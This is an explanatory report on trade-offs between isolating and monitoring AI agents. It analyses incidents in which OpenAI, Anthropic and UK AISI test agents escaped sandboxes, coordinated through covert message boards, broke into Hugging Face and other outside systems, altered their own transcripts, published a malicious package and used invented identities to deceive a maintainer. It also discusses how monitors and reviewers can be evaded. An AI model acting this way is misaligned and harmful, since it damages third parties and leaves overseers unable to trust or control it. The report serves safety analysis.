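# Isolating Dangerous AI or Keeping It Where It Can Be Watched

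## Isolation, monitoring and the reach of an accident

Isolation and monitoring are two ways of limiting the harm an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system does when it behaves in ways nobody intended. Isolation means cutting the system off from networks, places or people. Monitoring means observing its actions, outputs or reasoning closely enough to notice harmful behaviour. Developers generally want both, but the two can conflict. Isolating a system reduces the number of people it can harm, but may also hide it from those who would have noticed something wrong. A connected system is easier to watch, but any harm it causes can spread further.

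Tests of an AI model's hacking skills show the difficulty. Testers usually run the model as an agent, meaning it pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. To learn what a criminal could do with the agent, they have reason to give it what a criminal would have, including internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body for advanced models, gave its agents that access in the summer of 2026, and in a small number of runs they used it to act against real systems, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agent with no route to the internet could not have done this. Yet outsiders are sometimes the first to notice a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion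 and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED, but it could notice the agents only because they had already reached it.

In October 2026, 420 scientists called for both isolation and monitoring in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They urged organisations to disconnect cyber-capable models from the internet by default. To help outsiders monitor the models, they also wanted organisations to report containment failures to a new international body, with the reports eventually made public.

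### Four kinds of isolation

Describing a system as isolated is not very informative unless the description specifies from whom or from what. Isolation shrinks the blast radius, the set of people and systems that harm can reach if a safeguard fails. Different kinds of isolation do this in different ways, and they hide the system from different people.

Isolation from networks is the most familiar kind. Its strictest form is an air gap, where a system has no network connection to the outside. USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020) reproduces the official US definition, under which systems separated by an air gap are not physically connected and data moves between them only manually, under human control. A person can therefore still carry data across an air gap. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked air-gapped industrial control systems, probably got in on infected thumb drives,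 according to TechTarget.

A sandbox is a looser form of isolation, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists typical limits for an AI agent, such as a partial view of the file system, limited network access and no passwords or keys unless someone explicitly grants them. One unfiltered channel, or one helper program running outside the sandbox, makes the protection incomplete.

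Some proposals call for building laboratories for dangerous pathogens far from cities to isolate them from people. Distance does little to contain software, which travels over networks, but it matters once an AI system controls machinery. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a test of a warehouse robot in which a real gripper handles its load inside a guarded enclosure, so that a bad movement doesn't hit anyone.

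Isolating a model from outside people means keeping it secret. A company does this when its staff use a model that nobody else knows about, and a government does it when it runs a model on a classified network. Secrecy keeps out thieves and people who would misuse the model, but it also keeps out anyone who might have spotted a fault that the insiders missed.

The last kind is isolation from the developer. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and users reach it over a network, so the developer can inspect requests and withdraw access. An open-weight model's trained parameters can be downloaded by anyone and run without the developer. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that developers keep significant control over closed models, whereas malicious users can alter open-weight ones to get past the safeguards. But running a model independently of its developer can also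 help defenders. While investigating the July break-in, Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, because the safeguards on hosted models blocked attack material. Cloud Security Alliance adds that the switch kept sensitive data about the attack in-house.

These kinds of isolation don't always occur together. A downloaded model on a hobbyist's computer may have full internet access but no contact with its developer. A model on a classified network may have no internet connection, no outside observers and no contact with its developer.

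### Who is able to see

Monitorability is how easily a particular observer can detect harmful behaviour in a particular setting. AI researchers often use the word more narrowly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines it as whether a monitor can tell that a model is taking dangerous actions by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part must therefore appear in the text in a form the monitor can read. The researchers measured whether a human reader could follow the reasoning, and they regard the result as a lower bound because other monitors might catch more.

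Whether an observer notices a behaviour can depend on which parts of a model's output they see. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitors with different access to looped models, which pass data repeatedly through the same layers. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did much worse than monitors that saw its reasoning or all its messages. In several examples, a small model's reasoning explained how its answer was connected to a cue in the prompt, but the final answer left that explanation out. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and do not present them as evidence of deliberate concealment, but the examples show how much an observer can miss by seeing only the final answer.

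Five observers matter for most AI systems: the operator who runs the system, the developer who built the model, an independent evaluator, the government and the public. The observer with the most expertise often doesn't have the logs. In the UK AISI tests, OpenAI learned from the institute on August 3, 2026, that its models had gone beyond the scope of an evaluation that began on July 25. An observer who notices harmful behaviour may also be unable to stop it. The victim of an intrusion can lock its own systems, but only the operator can switch the agent off. The detection delay, the time from the start of harmful behaviour until someone notices and stops it, therefore depends on how quickly the observer who notices it can reach someone who can stop it.

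### A simple model of expected loss

A short formula makes the trade-off easier to reason about:

expected loss = b × (D + g × T)

Here b is the chance that harmful behaviour gets outside. D is first-contact harm, the harm done as soon as the system reaches the outside, before any observer could respond. The rate of further harm per day is g, and T is the detection delay in days, measured for simplicity from when the behaviour gets out. A monitor that stops an agent while it is still inside lowers b.

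The numbers in the following table are invented and measure harm in arbitrary units. The rate of further harm, g, is 10 a day throughout.

| Arrangement | b | T | Expected loss if D = 0 | Expected loss if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated and unwatched | 0.02 | 8 days | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Connected and watched | 0.2 | 1 hour (1/24 day) | 0.083 | 20.1 |
| Isolated and watched | 0.02 | 1 hour (1/24 day) | 0.008 | 2.0 |

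If first contact causes no harm, the isolated, unwatched system has an expected loss of 0.02 × (10 × 8), or 1.6. The connected system is ten times as likely to let harm out, but someone stops the harm within an hour, so its expected loss is only 0.2 × (10 ÷ 24), or about 0.083, which is about 19 times lower. If first-contact harm is 100, the isolated system has the lower expected loss, at 0.02 × (100 + 80), or 3.6, compared with 0.2 × (100 + 0.42), or about 20.1, for the connected system.

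The two arrangements are equal when 0.02 × (D + 80) = 0.2 × (D + 0.42), which gives a D of about 8.4, or as much harm as the system would do in about 20 hours at the later rate. The choice therefore depends on how large the initial damage is compared with the speed at which damage accumulates afterwards. An agent that copies itself onto rented servers may do little harm in its first minute, whereas one that publishes a stolen secret has done most of its harm before anyone reads the log. Even if monitors could stop the connected system instantly, the break-even value of D would rise only from 8.4 to 8.9, because faster monitoring reduces g × T but not D.

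The four kinds of isolation affect different terms. Cutting network links lowers b. Distance from people doesn't change b, but it lowers D and g because fewer people are within reach. Secrecy can lower b by keeping thieves away, but it can also lengthen T by shutting out people who would have raised the alarm. Isolation from the developer lengthens T wherever the developer would have been the first to notice.

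The formula treats g as constant, but harm that spreads from one computer to the next accelerates, so a long delay is worse than the formula suggests. The formula also omits what testers learn from a connected system. Singh and colleagues note that a supervised field trial under real operating conditions yields records of incidents and interventions that a simulation cannot supply, but it can also cause direct harm and put privacy at risk. A test that harms nobody but misses a dangerous fault may only postpone the harm until release.

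Isolation with monitoring is better than either of the other arrangements at any value of D, because it combines the low b of one with the short T of the other. The choice is hard only when an operator cannot reasonably have both isolation and monitoring.

### How one connection serves two purposes

Part of the difficulty is physical. Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe write that "the same connection can support observation and enable harm." Their example is a digital twin, a virtual model that receives live data from a real machine or plant. A two-way link between the twin and the plant can record the plant accurately, but it can also carry a hostile command into it. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a similar problem in OpenAI's own tests of its training environment, where links that the machines needed for metrics and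 logs gave test agents a way out.

The reverse failure is less obvious. An isolated experiment can contain every action and still leave behind a selectively edited record. To keep the two problems apart, *AI Sandboxes* treats a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

In the warehouse example, U is the robot's controller and E is its surroundings, partly simulated and partly real. The boundary B is a separate network and the guarded enclosure. Testers vary the inputs C, such as where objects lie, while the measuring equipment M records force and timing. If contact exceeds the permitted limit, the intervention I trips a safety relay. A is the saved evidence, and R is the remaining risk, including contact with humans, which the test does not represent.

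Harm spreads beyond a test when the boundary or the intervention fails. Operators get false assurance when someone or something alters the test's surroundings, inputs, measurements or saved evidence. The expected-loss formula covers only the first problem. An operator who relies on a falsified record may release an unsafe system, and the boundary around the original test will not protect the people who use it.

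Singh and colleagues also propose a rule for what a test entitles anyone to claim. Reviewers grade the evidence on each dimension d that a claim needs as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the claim gets the lowest of those grades:

L(claim) = min e(d)

Suppose an agent does well on simulated websites, and testers infer that it is safe to give it real accounts. They may have strong evidence on observability because their logs are complete. But if they have no evidence that permission controls would contain an agent with real accounts, the rule grades the whole claim "absent". This is stricter than the expected-loss formula, in which fast detection can make up for a leaky boundary. The difference is reasonable because the rule limits what testers may conclude. It does not estimate how much harm will follow or give a probability of safety.

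### The case for isolation and the case for monitoring

People who favour isolation argue first that some damage, called first-contact harm, is complete before anyone could respond, so even the fastest monitor cannot reduce it. They add that nobody can yet reliably predict how an agent will behave. The scientists who signed the October letter give this as their main reason for limiting what connected models may do. Partial restrictions have also already failed. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) reports that security experts think standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest cyber capabilities, since OpenAI's agents got around them.

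The remaining premise is that an agent that can escape may also be able to disable the monitoring. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits after the recent incidents found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. If all the premises are right, the dependable course is to leave the agent no route out. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026, when it said it would no longer let its most advanced models, known as frontier models, reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

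How far an air gap lowers b is open to dispute. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he was not convinced even an air gap would hold. *Дебати про безпеку штучного інтелекту стали нагадувати психлікарню* (Сизов, 2026) recounts his example from 2015 research, in which one computer sends a message by heating its processor and a second computer beside it reads the message from its own temperature sensor. The article calls such an escape unlikely at best. That seems right, since the second computer would need software that was already monitoring its sensor for the signal. Thumb drives and careless staff are more ordinary reasons to keep b above zero.

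The case for monitoring starts from such leaks. If every boundary eventually fails, and more capable agents find more ways through, operators have to plan for what happens after a failure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. In Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new capabilities, and that each change should prompt a new decision about whether to continue. Engineers cannot make those decisions by setting a boundary at the start. Harm also accumulates until someone stops it, so even a delay of hours can make it worse.

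The argument also needs the premise that isolation slows detection, which has little published support. NHIMG, a trade site, says that tighter isolation often reduces visibility and slows remediation, and that an air gap can make a vendor's remote monitoring or revocation service unreachable. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* says that models companies host themselves lack the built-in visibility of managed services, though the company sells security products and so has an interest in that conclusion. Both sources describe a monitor that is somewhere else and loses its connection, so they don't show that isolation must slow detection when the monitor is inside with the agent. The case for monitoring also doesn't address what happens when D is large.

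### Whether engineering and institutions can supply both

On a third view, the conflict comes mostly from how people build and govern these systems. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a controlled environment, such as a sandbox, makes an agent's workspace easier to inspect and its failures easier to reproduce and diagnose, which is seldom possible on the open internet. Government bodies now plan on this basis. UK AISI introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring together before it resumed most of its testing. In its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate expects the equipment around a test to both constrain and observe an agent.

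One technical option is a hardware data diode, a device that carries data in only one direction. A security expert, Keirstead, told The Stack that high-security tests normally put a sandbox behind one. A diode that only lets data in stops the agent from sending anything out, but it also keeps logs in, so the monitors and the people who respond to them have to be inside. A diode that only lets data out can deliver logs to outside reviewers but blocks any reply. The agent might still write something harmful into the logs, so the receiving computers have to treat them as untrusted.

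Abdollahi and colleagues propose a different design, called Airlock. It runs each agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a physical one, and pairs it with a second virtual machine, the gateway, which handles all the agent's network and storage traffic. Each virtual machine runs in its own trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware seals off from the rest of the computer, so an agent that took over the host computer should still be unable to interfere with the gateway. Because all this traffic passes through the gateway, operators can both block and record it there.

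Monitoring tools also need checking. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that software show users the "health" of an agent's sandbox, including its age and any evidence that activity has leaked out. It also warns that poor measures could lead users to believe that a broken sandbox is sound. For the same reason, Singh and colleagues want proof that a control was active during the run in question, and they warn that controls sharing a sensor, a clock or a chain of authority can fail together.

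Engineering helps less when an AI system is isolated from people. A data diode can carry logs out of a secret project, but someone outside needs permission to read them and authority to act on them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued in Fortune (2026) that private companies cannot be the only overseers of high-stakes decisions about AI, and that an agency should be in charge, backed by international commitments. Such an agency could gain access to a company's internal models or, with the right clearances, to a classified network. It would have much more trouble overseeing an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded one can run it without a gateway, log or monitor.

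## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had noticed an agent in the same research environment reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to. The case is about how a company responds to a warning, as well as about isolation and monitoring.

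OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the incident on August 26, 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave a detailed analysis of the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had not seen OpenAI's report before they published, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

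### A sandbox with one shared service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking skill. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial coding agents to stay within bounds, and without the tool that reviews risky actions before they happen.

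With those safeguards off, OpenAI depended on isolation. It ran each agent in its own sandbox and intended the agent to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. The agents needed software packages for their work, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service, inside its research network instead of letting the sandboxes contact public package sites. The agents could reach Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet, so it was the only program between them and the internet.

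An agent that looked around the same program could also see traces of others working in parallel. Many of the agents shared a login, and Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets kept searching for another way to pass.

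### From the first sighting to the break-in

The trouble started in training, before the July tests. On May 12, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became an improvised message board. The agents did not need to exploit a security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them the login. On May 26, agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

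On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued until the agents' traffic knocked out the package service late on July 4.

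Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the routes the agents had used and brought up a fresh copy early on July 6. The rebuild also wiped the message board, although the leaders of the response did not know the board existed or understand its significance. Tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, 47 hours after the new copy came online, agents reached the internet again by a different route, and they had a new message board the same day.

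On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens that users had left exposed in a public dataset, and it posted them for the other agents. Early on July 11, agents used exposed tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to extract credentials from its production servers. That afternoon they began running commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private code repositories and limited internal data. They had also taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13.

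Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and said it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's network. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual use of package-service credentials, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the system where OpenAI stores passwords and keys for its research environment, and gained full control of an underlying machine. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights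 that OpenAI learned of its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

The detection delay depends on which behaviour one measures.

| Behaviour | Began | First noticed | Stopped | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access through the original package service | May 26 | Around May 26, by an OpenAI team | July 5 | About 40 days |
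| Takeover of the original package service | June 26 | June 27, in part, by OpenAI responders | July 5 | About 9 days |
| Internet access through the rebuilt service | July 8 | July 19, by OpenAI's security tool | From July 19 | About 12 days |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | By July 13, by Hugging Face | July 13 | About 2 days |

It helps to split the delay T into two parts, the time until someone notices and the time from noticing until someone stops the behaviour:

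T = T(notice) + T(act)

An OpenAI team noticed the original service near the start of the 40-day delay, but the rebuilt service went unnoticed until the last few hours of the 12-day delay. A better monitor would have shortened the second delay considerably, but could have done little about the first unless it also changed how staff responded.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including full chains of thought. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

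If the investigators had stopped after two visits, their account would have rested on a minority of the evidence. Those visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their writers, they found that most of the activity related to the attack was missing. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of it. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for another six.

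OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited word-for-word quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts, so the investigators paraphrased many others. In exchange, they could publish a statement on whether the redactions mattered. They reported that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

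The investigation's limited scope matters more here than the redactions. It formally covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, and the team saw only one transcript from before the July 6 rebuild. It did not cover the sighting in May, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company responded or its plans for repair. The investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but almost none of why OpenAI let the June run continue. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

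Another weakness is that the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the models in the attack, because nobody could read so much text in six days. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and their summaries tended to reflect the outlook of the agent under review. The team saw no sign of deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

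### Coordination, and the altered transcripts

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack began, more than 90% joined in, most of them quickly. Some agents assigned work to dozens of others, and Wijk and colleagues doubt that a single agent could have done some of what the group did, even with much more time. So isolating the agents from one another would have mattered even if they had all still reached the internet.

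Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without solving their tasks. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag, and the attack could not have improved any score. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

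Agents also tampered with their own records because they expected a check. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, agents had altered parts of the record, for example by making one command appear while a different one ran. The alterations the team found were small and obvious tests, and setting them up left visible traces earlier in the transcript, though more careful forgeries might have escaped notice. A log that an agent can alter may therefore be wrong about what the agent did, and agents may have more reason to alter it if they expect someone to check it.

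Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or different episodes, but the discrepancy matters because a monitor can miss what an agent did if the record it reads has been altered.

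The agents were much more candid in their chains of thought than in their action logs. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from humans and no sign that agents were disguising their reasoning to fool the scorer. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

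Human action also did less to end the attack than one might think from the timeline. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, and all eleven agents identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators do not know why. The remaining agents copied more of Hugging Face's data, but the attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face locked them out. If the coordinators had kept running, the same two-day delay in detection might have led to much more harm to Hugging Face.

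### Whether other safeguards would have caught the agents

OpenAI argues that safeguards it already had, or has since built, would have made a large difference. Its evidence comes mostly from retrospective tests, in which engineers run a detector over records of a past incident. A good result shows that the detector could recognise a signal in those records. It is weaker evidence that the detector would catch the next incident, especially if the engineers had already studied the past one.

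That weakness applies to OpenAI's most important claim, which concerns software that reads agents' chains of thought. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI states that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But it also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A fairer test would freeze the monitor and try it on an incident its developers had never examined.

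The test would also need to count false alarms, for which OpenAI gives no figure. Even one false alarm in every 10,000 runs would produce 100 needless pages per million runs, and OpenAI's retrospective reviews alone covered millions. Staff who get many needless pages may start to dismiss the real ones.

Still, OpenAI's basic claim is plausible, because a monitor needs little special tuning to detect agents writing openly that they are attacking a company outside their task. The independent investigation supports OpenAI on this point, although it did not test the monitors.

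How much harm an earlier page would have prevented depends on when it came. Agents first ran their own code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on July 9, about 44 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face's servers. A page 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach could have prevented that breach but would have come too late for the Modal customer, while a page 48 hours before could have protected both. OpenAI's figure of "more than a day" is consistent with either time.

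A second retrospective test used auto-review, the production tool in which another model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Because the runs were recorded, the agents could not react. In a live run, a blocked agent can try something else, as these agents repeatedly did when they met an obstacle.

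Whether "most" is good enough depends on what a flag does. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions, a number invented for illustration, and agents make 20 separate attempts. If each flag blocks only the one action, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If any flag stops the whole test, the agents escape only if the reviewer misses their first attempt, which has a 10% chance of happening. The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which tends to overstate the agents' chances in the first case, since copies of one model are likely to repeat the same blocked moves. But an agent that finds a gap in the reviewer can also post it to a message board for the others.

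OpenAI's third result is stronger in one respect because it comes from new runs, in which the agents could respond to the changed conditions. The company built an evaluation to measure how often agents attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. With the production version of Codex, its coding agent, including the usual instructions and supporting software, the rate could fall to under 1% of the baseline. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and the figure is relative, so the number of remaining attacks depends on the baseline and on how many agents are running. Applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would leave about seven. But in July a single agent started the main message board, one found the tokens, and hundreds followed, so a rate measured agent by agent may not predict what a group of connected agents will do.

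Some production safeguards would undermine such a test if they were switched on. OpenAI notes that its customer filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. They would probably have flagged the permitted hacking too, since they are designed to block hacking, and the test would then have measured very little. Instructions to stay within bounds are easier to keep in place, but they may still change the result if the test is meant to show what a criminal could do with the model. The chain-of-thought monitor can watch for an escape without interfering with the permitted work.

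### Failed isolation, missing monitors or ignored warnings

Isolation failed, but the boundary had a deliberate opening in it. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the flaws that responders had found, but left the package service connected to the internet and within the agents' reach. Another flaw undid the repairs within two days. The incident is strong evidence against relying on a single shared service to keep capable agents offline. It is much weaker evidence about air gaps, because OpenAI did not have one.

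The argument that OpenAI lacked monitoring is also partly right. The company monitored its agents' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. This is probably why it went from July 8 to July 19 without noticing that its agents were online again. The lack of monitoring does not explain the earlier weeks, when ordinary security tools raised alerts and staff saw part of the problem.

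The best explanation for those weeks is that people saw the signals but did not fully act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company largely agrees, writing that in hindsight some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". By June 27, different people at the company had seen forbidden internet access, a message board and agents moving into the internal network, but nobody seems to have put these observations together. The leaders in charge on July 5 still didn't understand what the message board meant.

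One objection is that stopping the June run might only have postponed the break-in, since responders acted on July 5 and the agents were back online on July 8. But the July repairs treated the problem as a compromised server. They did not address the impossible tasks or the models that had learned to look for ways out.

Earlier action might have changed the models as well. The research agents that set up a new board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI's later review found that serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind that model, and that training had rewarded such behaviour. Besides letting harm accumulate, a delay during training can therefore produce a model more likely to cause harm later, an effect that the simple formula for expected loss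 leaves out.

Of the three explanations, the failure to act seems the most important for the period before July 7. It was probably also the easiest to avoid, because OpenAI already had the information. The missing monitors matter most after July 7, and better isolation would have helped throughout. By late August, OpenAI was tightening the network restrictions on its research agents and had begun to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in an evaluation.

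OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding to alerts. On June 27, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. Now, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and it is working towards automatic shutdown.

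The new rule might still have failed that day. The alert was about a network scan, which staff might not have rated most severe. They also knew the alert was genuine. They had traced it to a test in which agents were supposed to be hacking, and could easily have concluded that the scan was part of the test. To decide correctly, responders needed to know exactly which systems the agents were allowed to attack, and to treat any step beyond them as a reason to stop.

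## Tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that reached real systems

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. A few days later, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people online.

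Neither group of agents had to escape, because both already had internet access. Anthropic thought its agents were offline, while UK AISI had connected its agents on purpose. Lowenstein, a law firm, warns that treating these incidents and OpenAI's as one problem will lead to the wrong remedies. The network repairs do differ, but the most troubling conduct in both tests came from the same model, Claude Mythos 5, so comparing the tests helps separate the effects of test design from those of the model.

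### How the agents came to be online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden flag. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

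UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers a single evaluation, in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. The agents had internet access, which made the test more realistic and let them download tools. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the task to solve it.

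Both testers had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and isolated the agents from the testers' own important systems. Anthropic used separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. UK AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox into its network. This isolation protected the testers, but everyone else on the internet was still exposed to the agents.

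### What each model did

Anthropic later found a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes all four, each involving a different model.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session failing to find the flag on its intended target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. The model attacked that company's systems in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it deleted a user's account. In its reasoning, the model described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network.

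Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Early on, it reasoned that this would be unacceptable if the internet was real, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely examine new software. The model used credentials leaked by one firm to enter its live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, and the run timed out while the model was preparing another.

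During a test of an internal research model, the test environment automatically shut down the machine the model was targeting. The model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It later identified the company as real and stopped the attack.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed, as did seven later attempts. It then broke into an outside machine and read one person's private information.

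In the UK test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It took 17 of the 19 actions that UK AISI catalogued, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

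The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. They had found a way to cooperate from separate sandboxes, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

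### How Anthropic found the intrusions, and how late

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It started the review on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500.

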